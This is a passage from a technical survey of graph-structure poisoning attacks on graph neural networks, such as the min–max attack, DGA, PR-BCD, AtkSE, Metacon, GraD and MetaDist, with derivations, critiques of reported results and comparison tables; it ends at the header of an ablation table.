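A poisoned graph can also overfit to the model whose weights the attacker froze. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that transferred graphs did more damage when the victim started from the same random seed as the attacker's model, especially when the victim was ProGNN, a defence that learns a cleaned version of the graph together with the weights. An attacker normally does not know the victim's seed, so the researchers trained several models on the clean graph with different seeds and picked one at random for each PGD step. This made the attack much less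 dependent on the seed and required only a few more training runs.

Attacks on single nodes also show that retraining does not usually undo the harm. Geisler and colleagues attacked individual nodes while keeping the model's weights fixed, changing at most half as many edges as the node had, and then retrained GCNs on the changed graphs. The attack success rate rose from 65% before retraining to 79% after on Cora-ML, and from 66% to 78% on Citeseer. On a much larger citation graph, with a limit of a quarter as many edges as the node had, the success rate fell from 92% to 82%. A global attack makes far fewer changes per node, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much it would reduce accuracy over a whole test set.

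### Alternating between the graph and the weights

Xu and colleagues also proposed an attack for victims that retrain. It looks for a graph on which even the best weights have a high loss:

$$\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \; \min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(A', \theta).$$

They call it the min–max attack because they write the attacker's goal as minimising the negative of this loss, which swaps the min and the max. The attacker and the victim share a single loss $\mathcal{L}$ in this formula, while the bilevel problem has an attack loss for the attacker and a training loss for the victim.

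If the attacker's goal is to raise the training loss, the two problems coincide. The trained weights $\theta^*(A')$ minimise the training loss by definition, so

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(A', \theta^*(A')) = \min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(A', \theta).$$

Here the attack loss is the negative of the training loss, in the sign convention of Xu and colleagues. Meta-Train has the same objective.

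The problems differ if the attacker cares about the unlabelled nodes, as in Meta-Self. For every graph,

$$\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(A', \theta) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(A', \theta^*(A')).$$

The left side is the loss with the weights that are best for the attacked nodes, and the right side is the loss with the weights the victim actually gets by training on the labelled nodes. A min–max attacker therefore assumes a better victim than the real one. Xu and colleagues write their loss as a sum over all nodes, so if the attacker fills in the hidden labels with pseudo-labels, the simulated victim also trains on those.

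This can make an attacker overlook very harmful graphs. In the weight-swap experiment, clean weights still reached 0.83 accuracy on the poisoned graph, so good weights for it existed but training failed to find them. An attacker who judges a graph by the best possible weights would see little damage.

To solve the min–max problem, Xu and colleagues alternate between the two levels. They take 20 gradient steps on the weights, then one PGD step on the graph, and repeat. The weights carry over from one round to the next, so the attack never trains a model from scratch. In the graph step, the attacker treats the current weights as constants and leaves out

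$$\left(\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial A'}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta},$$

the term for how the weights will respond to the change. As with the first-order approximation of 2019, this omission is harmless if the attack loss is the training loss and the weights have reached a minimum. With a different attack loss, extra weight steps between graph steps cannot restore the term, because they only update the weights for changes that the attacker has already made.

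Alternation can stall even when the two problems coincide. In the earlier example with one model weight, $\theta$, the training loss is $\tfrac12(\theta(1-a)-1)^2$, where $a$ is the weight of an edge the attacker could insert. For any $a$ below 1, setting $\theta$ to $1/(1-a)$ fits the label exactly and reduces the loss to zero. At $a=1$, the loss is ½ for every $\theta$, so the best attack is to insert the edge fully. But once $\theta$ has fitted the label at a smaller $a$, the gradient with respect to $a$ is zero. The attacker can make progress only while $\theta$ has not yet fitted the label. At $a=0$ and $\theta=0.5$, for example, the gradient is 0.25.

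In adversarial training, the defender chooses the weights and the attacker then chooses a graph. The min–max attack reverses this order. Xu and colleagues prove that, for the same loss, the attacker does at least as well moving second as moving first. This formalizes the observation that evasion is easier than poisoning.

### Results for the min–max attack

The table shows the GCN's error, in percent, that Xu and colleagues reported for a 5% budget. The middle columns use weights trained on the clean graph, and the right-hand columns use retrained weights.

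| Attack | Cora, fixed | Citeseer, fixed | Cora, retrained | Citeseer, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.2 | 28.9 | – | – |
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 | – | – |
| Greedy, without retraining | 25.2 | 34.6 | – | – |
| Meta-Self | 22.7 | 31.2 | 29.6 | 39.7 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 36.0 | – | – |
| PGD, margin | 27.8 | 37.1 | – | – |
| Min–max, cross-entropy | 26.4 | 34.1 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
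| Min–max, margin | 26.0 | 34.7 | 30.5 | 39.6 |

With retrained weights, min–max appears slightly stronger than Meta-Self on Cora and no stronger on Citeseer. But its retrained weights come from the alternating procedure itself, whereas a real victim would train from scratch on the finished graph. Xu and colleagues concede that the comparison is "not quite fair", because these weights could be suboptimal and lower the accuracy on their own. The 30.8% and 30.5% figures may therefore be partly due to poor training rather than the poisoned graph.

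Later evidence on alternating optimisation is unfavourable but limited. Mujkanovic and colleagues write that it proved even weaker than transferring an evasion attack, but they say so in one sentence of background and give no figures, so the size of the difference is not established. They also do not list min–max among the attacks in their own experiments. The claim fits the theory, since alternation requires repeated weight updates yet still omits the term that makes poisoning different from evasion.

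Even with fixed weights, Meta-Self raised the error on Cora by 4.5 points here, compared with only 2 points in Zügner and Günnemann's weight-swap experiment, which had five times the budget. The two experiments used different versions of the Cora graph and different numbers of labels, so how much of the damage is direct and how much comes through training probably varies with the set-up.

### One step of retraining on a continuous graph

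The Differentiable Graph Attack (DGA) of 2023 brings back part of the missing term at a much lower cost than unrolling a full training run. As *Everything Perturbed All at Once* describes it, the attacker trains a GCN once on the clean graph. The adjacency matrix then becomes a matrix $P$ of positive edge scores, which the attacker adjusts by gradient descent. To see how the model would react to a new graph, the attacker updates the trained weights by one step:

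$$\hat\theta = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(P, \theta).$$

The attack loss uses $\hat\theta$ in place of fully retrained weights. Its gradient is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{dP} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial P} - \alpha\, \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}}{\partial P\,\partial\theta}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \hat\theta}.$$

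This is the meta-gradient for a training run of length one that starts from the clean weights. The second term contains a mixed second derivative, which one version of the attack, DGA-FDA, estimates by finite differences. It moves the weights slightly forwards and backwards along $v = \partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}/\partial\hat\theta$ and compares the two gradients:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}}{\partial P\,\partial\theta}\,v \approx \frac{1}{2\delta}\left[\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}}{\partial P}(\theta+\delta v) - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}}{\partial P}(\theta-\delta v)\right].$$

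The attacker needs two extra first-order gradients and no stored training history. The other version, DGA-FOA, drops the second term.

"One-step" accurately describes only DGA-FDA. In the settings listed in *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, DGA-FOA fine-tunes the weights for 50 to 200 iterations, so it follows them through more updates than DGA-FDA does. It does not differentiate through those updates.

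The attacker draws a sparse graph before each update, because a dense matrix of scores would make every node a neighbour of every other. For each node, the attacker adds random noise to the logarithms of its edge scores and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest values. With Gumbel noise, this amounts to drawing $k$ neighbours without replacement, with higher-scoring neighbours more likely to be drawn. On Cora, final accuracy at a 5% budget differed by 0.3 points between $k=1$ and $k=4$, well within the variation between runs.

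The attacker applies the budget $\Delta$ only after the optimisation, so one optimisation can produce poisoned graphs for any budget. Each possible flip gets a probability based on how far its final score has moved from its value in the original graph towards the flipped value. The attacker then draws several sets of $\Delta$ flips from these probabilities and keeps the set with the best attack loss.

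Starting from clean weights can hide damage that would prevent a new model from learning, as the one-weight example shows. Training on the clean graph gives $\theta = 1$. One further step of size 0.5 gives the derivative $d\hat\theta/da = 0.5$, which has the same sign as the derivative after full training, +1. But if the attacker inserts the edge completely, the labelled node's feature and the training gradient both become zero, so a single step leaves the weight at 1 and the attack seems to have failed. A victim who trains from scratch starts with a weight of zero and stays there, which is the worst outcome for the test node.

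*Everything Perturbed All at Once* also proves that, under smoothness assumptions, the average squared gradient after $T$ updates falls in proportion to $1/T$, down to a level set by the error from sampling edges. This guarantee applies to the one-step objective and does not cover the gap between one step and a full training run.

### Accuracy, time and memory against Metattack

Every comparison below uses GCNs trained from scratch on the finished graphs. *Everything Perturbed All at Once* reports the accuracies in the table, which are percentages averaged over ten runs. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

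| Attack | Citeseer, 1% | Citeseer, 5% | Cora, 1% | Cora, 5% | PolBlogs, 1% | PolBlogs, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.8 | 71.8 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| DICE | 71.4 | 70.1 | 82.4 | 81.5 | 92.4 | 86.9 |
| Meta-Self | 71.5 | 66.9 | 82.1 | 75.5 | 85.0 | 76.4 |
| DGA-FOA | 68.8 | 66.9 | 79.9 | 78.1 | 91.3 | 87.0 |
| DGA-FDA | 68.5 | 67.5 | 81.2 | 79.5 | 90.9 | 87.6 |

DGA did best with small budgets on the citation graphs. With a budget of 1% of Cora's edges, or about 50 flips, DGA-FOA lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, compared with 1.5 for Meta-Self. Flipping another 4% of the edges lowered it by less than 2 more points, while Meta-Self kept improving and ended up the stronger attack. This may be because DGA draws all its flips from one set of scores, so a larger budget brings in weaker candidates, whereas Metattack recalculates its scores after every flip.

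On PolBlogs, DGA was much weaker than Meta-Self at every budget and about as strong as DICE. It trailed the best attack by 6 to 11 points in all three PolBlogs comparisons, so *Everything Perturbed All at Once* is too generous in claiming that DGA matches or nearly matches the best attack in eight of the nine comparisons overall.

DGA-FOA did more damage than DGA-FDA in seven of the nine comparisons, although it leaves out second derivatives. This is surprising because the first-order attack failed in 2019. The results do not show whether second derivatives help, because DGA-FOA also fine-tunes for at least 50 times as many iterations. But they suggest that a first-order attack can work when it adjusts all edges together and updates the weights as the edges change.

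The poisoned graphs also affected models other than the GCN. At a 5% budget, DGA-FDA lowered DeepWalk's accuracy on Citeseer from 69.8% to 65.2%, while Meta-Self had almost no effect. Graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, lost less than 2 percentage points on both citation graphs. On PolBlogs, DeepWalk kept an accuracy of 92% after Meta-Self, whereas Zügner and Günnemann reported a 59% error rate (41% accuracy) for the same combination. DeepWalk's results evidently depend heavily on the experimental set-up.

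Time and memory are DGA's main selling points. All the measurements below come from one 24 GB graphics card.

| | Citeseer, 1% | Citeseer, 5% | Cora, 1% | Cora, 5% | PolBlogs, 1% | PolBlogs, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Self, seconds | 31 | 114 | 33 | 172 | 46 | 225 |
| DGA-FOA, seconds | 14 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| Meta-Self, GB | 7.0 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 22.0 | 5.1 | 18.5 |
| DGA-FOA, GB | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

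At a 5% budget, DGA-FOA was 8 to 17 times faster than Meta-Self and used 13 to 17 times less memory. At 1%, it was only 2 to 4 times faster. Metattack took less than four minutes in every case, so the time saved hardly matters for a single attack on graphs of this size.

Part of DGA-FOA's memory advantage over Metattack probably comes from how Metattack was implemented. On Citeseer, Metattack's memory use grew by 10.6 GB between the 1% and 5% budgets, or about 70 MB per additional flip. The algorithm does not require this growth, because it retrains from new random weights and needs to store only the current graph. The measurements used the DeepRobust library, which may have retained intermediate results from earlier flips. At a 1% budget, where this effect is smaller, DGA-FOA used about five times less memory than Meta-Self.

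The reported times also exclude tuning. *Everything Perturbed All at Once* selected DGA's settings on validation data but ran Metattack with its defaults. For DGA-FOA on Citeseer, the listed options allow 3,920 combinations, which would take about 15 hours to try at 14 seconds each. The search may have covered only some of them, but tuning one attack and not the other favours the tuned attack in both the accuracy results and the reported times.

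### Memory on larger graphs

DGA, PGD and Metattack all assign a number to every pair of nodes. If these are 32-bit (four-byte) numbers, the full matrix for a graph with $N$ nodes takes $4N^2$ bytes. For Cora-ML, which has 2,810 nodes, this is about 32 MB. The middle column of the table applies the formula to larger graphs, and the last column gives the size Geisler and colleagues list for storing only the existing edges.

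| Graph | Nodes | One full matrix | Existing edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 32 MB | 0.2 MB |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 1.6 GB | 1.8 MB |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 115 GB | 23 MB |

The citation network ogbn-arxiv, from the Open Graph Benchmark, a standard collection of larger datasets, has 60 times as many nodes as Cora-ML, so its matrix is about 3,600 times as large. Using the graph's symmetry would halve the matrix's 115 GB, but half is still far more than the 11 GB on the cards Geisler and colleagues used for most of their experiments. An attack also needs several arrays of this size, for the graph, its normalised version, the gradient and intermediate results. Their estimate of 20 GB for attacking PubMed corresponds to about 13 matrices for that graph.

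Training a GCN requires storing only the existing edges, but an attacker also needs a gradient for each edge that could be inserted. Geisler and colleagues avoid computing all these gradients by considering only a random block of $b$ node pairs at a time. Their method, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works like PGD within the block. After each gradient step and projection, it keeps the pairs whose flip probability is still positive, up to half the block, and replaces the rest with new random pairs. If more than half have positive probabilities, it keeps those with the highest. After a set number of rounds, the attack stops sampling new pairs but continues to adjust the remaining probabilities before drawing the final flips.

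Memory for the flips now depends on $b$ instead of $N^2$. A block of one million pairs needs about 20 MB if the attacker stores two 8-byte node numbers and a 4-byte probability for each pair. The block has to be larger than the budget so that the attacker can use all the allowed flips.

The search misses most of the possible edges. ogbn-arxiv has 14.3 billion pairs of nodes, so 200 rounds with blocks of one million pairs can cover at most 1.4% of them. This works if many different flips do similar damage, so that a random sample contains enough good ones. On Cora-ML, with a 10% budget and fixed weights, PR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, slightly below the 66.2% that PGD achieved with the full matrix. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, but more rounds made up for smaller blocks. On ogbn-arxiv, training a model and running 500 rounds of the attack together took less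 than two minutes.

These experiments held the weights fixed. The easiest way to poison a large graph is to run such an attack and then retrain the model on the altered graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues did this on ogbn-arxiv with blocks of one million node pairs. They used a single random seed, so the experiment shows that the method is feasible but not how much the damage varies between seeds.

*Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) combines PR-BCD with the principle of Meta-PGD, which applies PGD to gradients taken through training. The attacker can then account for retraining without needing a gradient for every pair of nodes. However, sampling pairs does not shorten the training history. For a GCN with 64 hidden units, the hidden layer's output on ogbn-arxiv takes up 43 MB, so storing it for 100 training steps would require 4.3 GB, far more than the block of candidate flips.

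Unrolling fewer steps would reduce this in proportion. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest doing so to scale direct poisoning, arguing that Metattack needs very few training steps to be effective. But Zügner and Günnemann's own results with only ten steps were mixed.

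## Correcting the meta-gradient: misplaced edges, wasted budget and stale labels, 2020–2026

PGD, the min–max attack and DGA save computation by leaving out some or all of the training term. Other researchers kept Metattack's slower procedure, which retrains the model and recomputes the meta-gradient for every flip, and tried to choose better flips. They argued that the edge with the top score may be a poor choice, that nearly all flips land next to labelled nodes, that much of the budget goes to nodes the model already gets wrong, and that the pseudo-labels go out of date as the graph changes.

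### Looking past the top-scored edge

Metattack flips the node pair with the highest score and never checks whether the flip raised the attack loss. In *Exploratory adversarial attacks on graph neural networks*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2020) argue that the largest gradient can mislead the attacker because edges are discrete. Their attack, EpoAtk, generates, evaluates and recombines candidate flips. In *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) write that EpoAtk, with a small probability, passes over the top-scored edge and chooses among many candidates by their loss values. A journal version of the EpoAtk paper, *Exploratory adversarial attacks on graph neural networks for semi-supervised node classification* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), adds three evaluation functions that use the unlabelled nodes.

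Lin and colleagues report that EpoAtk improves significantly on earlier attacks, but other groups have not seen this in the gray-box setting. In Liu and colleagues' tests with a 5% budget, GCNs kept 77.0% accuracy on Cora after EpoAtk and 75.8% after Meta-Self, and the gap widened to 5 to 7 points on the other graphs. EpoAtk was originally a white-box attack, so the move to gray-box may have hurt it more than the exploration did.

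### Averaging out errors in the gradient

Liu and colleagues proposed their own attack, AtkSE, which corrects three sources of error in the gradient. One is the familiar problem that a gradient describes a small change while a flip takes an edge all the way from 0 to 1. AtkSE averages the gradient over the whole interval:

$$g_{uv} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial a_{uv}}\, da_{uv} \approx \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial a_{uv}}\right|_{a_{uv}=s/5}.$$

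In the four-node example, inserting the edge a–c lowers node a's value by 0.59. The gradient at the start predicts a drop of 0.875, while the average of the gradients at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 predicts 0.55, which is much closer. Sampling five points for millions of pairs would take too long, so the attacker samples them only for the 64 pairs with the highest ordinary scores, in batches of 16.

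The exact integral is the attack loss with the edge minus the attack loss without it. An attacker could compute it without sampling error by flipping each of the 64 candidates and recomputing the loss. Liu and colleagues do not retrain the model at the intermediate values, so the average measures only an edge's direct effect on the predictions. In the example with one weight, where the edge harms the test node only through training, the integral would be zero.

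The second source of error is the surrogate's random starting weights. Liu and colleagues retrained a surrogate 500 times on the same graph and recorded the gradient for two edges. The gradients averaged about 0.004 and 0.007, but their distributions overlapped, so a single training run could rank the edges the wrong way round. Training several surrogates for each flip would fix this but take several times as much computation. AtkSE instead adds 0.8 times the accumulated gradient from the previous iteration to the new one. After many flips, the newest gradient carries a fifth of the total weight. If the noise were independent between iterations and the true gradients stayed the same, this would cut the noise's standard deviation to a third. However, the true gradients change because every flip changes the graph.

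Small changes in the node features also make the gradient fluctuate, so the attacker averages the gradient over five copies of the features, each with random noise too small to affect the model's accuracy much.

With all three corrections and a 5% budget, AtkSE lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 73.7%, 2.1 points lower than Meta-Self did. Its advantage over Meta-Self was 2.2 points on Cora-ML, 0.9 on Citeseer and 4.3 on PolBlogs. No single correction accounts for this advantage. Each was removed in turn, and the results were averaged over the four graphs and two victims, GCN and GraphSAGE, a GNN that combines each node's features with a summary of its neighbours'. Removing the momentum weakened the attack by 0.9 points, removing the sampling along the flip by 0.8 and removing the feature noise by 0.5. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs.

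*Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2021) changes the surrogate model itself so that its gradient guides the attacker better.

### Why the flips gather around labelled nodes

Zhan and Pei (2021), in *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, found that once Metattack had changed 20% of all edges in Cora, it had made more flips between pairs of training nodes than there were original edges between them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense From a Data Distribution Perspective*, also found that flips are spread unevenly over the graph, with nearly all of them falling around the training nodes in poisoning attacks.

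*Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (Yoon, In and colleagues, 2024) counted the flips on Citeseer at a 5% budget, with 10% of the nodes labelled. The counts are averages, so some are fractions.

| Attack | Both nodes labelled | One node labelled | Neither labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 4.5 | 177.5 | 0.5 |
| EpoAtk | 31.5 | 151.0 | 0.0 |
| AtkSE | 20.0 | 162.5 | 0.0 |
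| PGD, cross-entropy | 4.0 | 54.0 | 121.5 |
| PGD, margin | 7.0 | 55.0 | 115.5 |

About 81% of node pairs on this graph contain no labelled node, but Metattack flipped almost none of them. The average labelled node had about nine times as many changed edges as the average unlabelled one. PGD, which keeps the weights fixed, made about two thirds of its flips between unlabelled nodes.

The difference follows from the chain rule, which splits the meta-gradient into a direct term and a training term. The training term is zero for an edge whose ends are both more than two steps from every labelled node. PGD with fixed weights has no training term.

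This accounts for edges within two steps of a labelled node, but Metattack mostly picks edges that touch one. Suppose every node has four neighbours, so every nonzero entry of the normalised matrix is 1/5 and every two-step path has a weight of 1/25, or 0.04. If the attacker connects a labelled node $i$ to a distant node $v$, and we ignore the small change in normalisation, $i$ now reaches $v$ by two paths and each of $v$'s four neighbours by one. These six paths give the new nodes a total weight of 0.24 in $i$'s aggregated features. If the attacker instead connects one of $i$'s neighbours to $v$, $i$ reaches only $v$, by a single path with a weight of 0.04. An edge at the labelled node therefore has about six times as much influence on what the model learns from that node.

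Yoon and colleagues tested this explanation. After ten training steps, the direct part of the meta-gradient was about the same size for all kinds of pairs, while the training part was much larger for pairs with a labelled node. When they labelled more nodes, the flips generally spread out. Keeping the surrogate's weights fixed also spread out the flips, but the attack then did less damage.

### Is the clustering a fault?

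Li and colleagues attribute the strength of gradient-based attacks to the distribution of the data, which Yoon and colleagues summarise as a distribution shift. On this account, the attack works because its flips cluster around labelled nodes. If the flips corrupt the neighbourhoods of those nodes and leave most others alone, the model trains on nodes that no longer resemble the ones it has to classify. This fits the weight-swap experiment of 2019, in which weights trained on the clean graph worked well on the poisoned one, but weights trained on the poisoned graph failed even on the clean one.

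Zhan and Pei found some support for this when they changed DICE to put a tenth of its flips between training nodes and the rest on pairs with exactly one training node. The change made little difference at small budgets but made DICE much stronger at larger ones, raising its misclassification rate by 56% when the budget was half of all edges.

The clustering also makes the attack easy to avoid if the defender has labels that the attacker did not expect. Zhan and Pei trained a GCN on the validation nodes instead of the training nodes, using the same number of labels. On Cora, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 81.2% with 10% of edges changed, and from 55.9% to 80.5% with 20% changed. This only works if the validation set is hidden from the attacker, who could otherwise poison the neighbourhoods of both sets.

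Zhan and Pei proposed BBGA, an attack designed to remove the dependence on a particular training set. The attacker groups the nodes by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph, and treats the groups as classes. The attacker then divides the nodes into several parts, trains on each part in turn, adds up each node pair's scores and rejects pairs whose scores vary too much. In Yoon and colleagues' tests at a 5% budget, BBGA lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora by only 0.9 points. BBGA also doesn't use the true training labels, so the even spread may not be the only reason it is weak.

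Yoon and colleagues regard the clustering as a bias and tried to reduce it without giving up the meta-gradient. In their attack, Metacon, the surrogate minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sur}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}},$$

where the added loss includes the unlabelled nodes. It is a contrastive loss, which needs no labels. The attacker makes a second version of the graph by dropping some edges at random and compares the surrogate's predictions on the two. Let $p_u$ be the vector of class probabilities for node $u$ on the current graph and $\hat p_u$ the vector on the altered copy. Write $s_{uk}$ for the cosine similarity of $p_u$ and $\hat p_k$, and $r_{uk}$ for that of $\hat p_u$ and $\hat p_k$. The loss for $u$ is then

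$$\ell(u) = \ln\left(1 + \sum_{k\neq u}\left(e^{s_{uk}-s_{uu}} + e^{r_{uk}-s_{uu}}\right)\right).$$

It is small when the two predictions for $u$ agree with each other and differ from those for other nodes. An edge between two unlabelled nodes now affects the surrogate's training, so it has a training term.

This version, Metacon-S, compares every node with every other and needed 22.4 GB of memory on Cora, while Metattack needed 5.5 GB. Metacon-D needed 6.3 GB because it compares the columns of the prediction matrix, one per class, instead of pairs of nodes. It rewards agreement between the two versions of the graph and penalises columns that hardly vary from node to node or are correlated with each other.

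Yoon and colleagues prove that their contrastive loss is an upper bound on the cross-entropy if the surrogate is linear, the classes are balanced and the average predictions on the two graphs are equal. They take this to mean that both losses move the surrogate in the same direction. They also tested replacing the contrastive loss with one that trains the surrogate to predict which nodes share an edge. This loss also covers unlabelled nodes, but it made the attack weaker than Metattack on Cora and much weaker on Citeseer. Including unlabelled nodes in the training loss is therefore not enough to improve on Metattack.

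At a 5% budget, the GCN's accuracy was lower under Metacon-D than under Metattack by 1.6 points on Cora, 2.0 on Citeseer, 1.4 on PolBlogs and 0.7 on Cora-ML. These gains are small, since the standard deviations over five runs are mostly around one point.

The word "bias" is also debatable. The victim trains only on the labelled nodes, so edges near them do have more influence on its weights. Metattack's derivative is correct in this respect, while Metacon differentiates through a training procedure that the victim does not use. Metacon may still do better because it leads a greedy search to flips that the search would otherwise miss, or because it relies less on the details of one surrogate, but it does not solve the original bilevel problem more exactly.

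### Budget spent on nodes already lost

Once the attacker has pushed a node into the wrong class, further edge flips against it add no errors. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* that the cross-entropy loss keeps leading the attacker to target such nodes. Their attack, GraD, changes only the attack loss.

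Let $q$ be the probability that the retrained surrogate assigns to a node's pseudo-label. An attacker using cross-entropy tries to raise $-\ln q$, whose derivative with respect to $q$ has magnitude $1/q$. A node with $q = 0.1$ therefore gets four times the weight of a node with $q = 0.4$. As the attack proceeds, $q$ falls further for nodes that are already misclassified, so their weight grows.

Peng and Xu follow the gradient one step further back, to the logits, which are the scores $z_c$ that the softmax turns into probabilities. Write $t$ for the pseudo-label and $q_c$ for the probability of class $c$, so that $q = q_t$. For the cross-entropy,

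$$\frac{\partial(-\ln q)}{\partial z_t} = -(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial(-\ln q)}{\partial z_c} = q_c \quad (c \neq t).$$

The probabilities of the other classes add up to $1-q$, so the absolute values add up to $2(1-q)$. GraD minimises the probability $q$ itself. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial z_t} = q(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial q}{\partial z_c} = -q\,q_c \quad (c \neq t),$$

and their absolute values add up to $2q(1-q)$. The only difference is the factor $q$, which shrinks the gradient of nodes that the model already gets wrong.

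Geisler and colleagues had proposed another loss with this property in their 2021 work on large graphs, the tanh margin:

$$\tanh\left(\max_{c\neq t} z_c - z_t\right).$$

The quantity in brackets is the margin $m$ by which the best wrong class beats the pseudo-label, and it is negative while the prediction still matches. The hyperbolic tangent flattens out towards −1 and +1, so neither a safe node nor a lost one has much gradient. Two logits change by $1-\tanh^2 m$ each, in opposite directions, which gives a total of $2(1-\tanh^2 m)$. With two classes, one can compute this from $q$ and compare all three losses:

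| Probability of the pseudo-label, $q$ | Cross-entropy, $2(1-q)$ | Probability, $2q(1-q)$ | Tanh margin, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.095 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.022 |

The attacker compares flips under a single loss, so only the proportions within a column matter. Cross-entropy gives a lost node almost twice the weight of an undecided one, while the probability loss gives it less than a fifth of that node's weight and the tanh margin about a ninetieth. For a node classified correctly with 95% confidence, cross-entropy and the probability loss have almost the same gradient, so the two attacks differ mainly in how they weight undecided and lost nodes. These weights are only one factor in the meta-gradient, and the other is how strongly an edge can move a node's logits.

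The surrogate's confidence after each attack fits the argument. Liu and colleagues found that its confidence was above 0.9 for most nodes on the clean citation graphs. After Meta-Self, its confidence was very high for many nodes and very low for many others. GraD left fewer nodes at both extremes.

In the GraD paper, the new loss lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 71.4% at a 5% budget, compared with 75.8% under Meta-Self. Accuracy was also lower than under Meta-Self by 4.6 points on Citeseer and 6.3 on PolBlogs, but by only 1.2 on Cora-ML. On most graphs, changing this one function in the code thus reduced accuracy more than AtkSE's three corrections combined. However, GraD concentrates its flips on labelled nodes. Yoon and colleagues found that 175 of its roughly 181 flips on Citeseer joined a labelled node to an unlabelled one.

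A poisoning attacker has some reason to keep pushing misclassified nodes further past the decision boundary, because the victim retrains from new random weights and a node just across the boundary may be classified correctly again. The best attack loss probably gives misclassified nodes some weight, though far less than cross-entropy does.

### Soft labels and a teacher that changes

Meta-Self and GraD both compute their pseudo-labels once, on the clean graph. Peng and Xu object that a single class per node hides the surrogate's uncertainty and that the labels become stale as the graph changes. Their attack, MetaDist, adapts knowledge distillation, in which a "student" model normally learns to imitate a "teacher". The student is the surrogate, which still trains on the current poisoned graph. The teacher starts as a model trained on the clean graph and supplies soft pseudo-labels, which give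 each node a probability $p_c$ for every class $c$. The attacker looks for flips that drive the student's probabilities $q_c$ away from the teacher's.

To measure the distance, one can use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}, \qquad D(Q\|P) = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

If the teacher assigns all its probability to one class, the forward KL divergence equals the cross-entropy, $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the student's probability for that class, so it has the same weakness. MetaDist maximises the reverse KL divergence instead. This requires soft labels, because the reverse divergence is infinite if the student assigns any probability to a class to which the teacher assigns none.

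Reverse KL is closely related to GraD's loss. With two classes, the absolute values of its logit gradient add up to

$$2q(1-q)\left|\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right|,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the teacher's preferred class. This is the gradient of the probability loss multiplied by the gap between the two models. For a teacher with $p = 0.99$, it comes to 0.72 at $q = 0.05$, 2.30 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.16 at $q = 0.95$. A lost node gets 31% of the weight of an undecided one, more than with GraD but much less than with cross-entropy. The peak is at about $q = 0.4$, when the student has already switched to the wrong class, so the attack pushes nodes some way past the boundary.

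Peng and Xu observed this in the poisoned models. When models poisoned by GraD misclassified a node, their confidence in the wrong class was mostly between 0.4 and 0.7, while for MetaDist it was mostly close to 1. Peng and Xu attribute this to reverse KL being "mode-seeking". That term describes the effect of minimising reverse KL, whereas the attacker maximises it, but the outcome is similar because the divergence is largest when the student puts all its probability on the class to which the teacher assigns the least.

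They also argue that reverse KL's larger gradients, more than ten times those of the probability loss in their measurements, improve the signal-to-noise ratio. That is less convincing, because multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking of the flips unchanged and also multiplies the noise from the surrogate's training by ten. The way the loss distributes weight between nodes, however, can help.

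The other new component keeps the teacher up to date. Retraining it fully on each poisoned graph would turn it into a copy of the student and leave nothing to maximise. If it kept its clean weights and merely made new predictions on the poisoned graph, those predictions could become unreliable. After each student training run, Peng and Xu therefore give the teacher a single step in the direction of the student's last training gradient:

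$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{teacher}} - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(A', \theta_{\text{student}}).$$

The teacher then predicts new soft labels on the current graph, and the attacker uses them to choose the next flip.

Peng and Xu removed parts of the attack one at a time to see which ones matter. The table shows the GCN's accuracy in percent at a 5% budget, so a higher number means that the removal weakened the attack more.

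| Version of MetaDist | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
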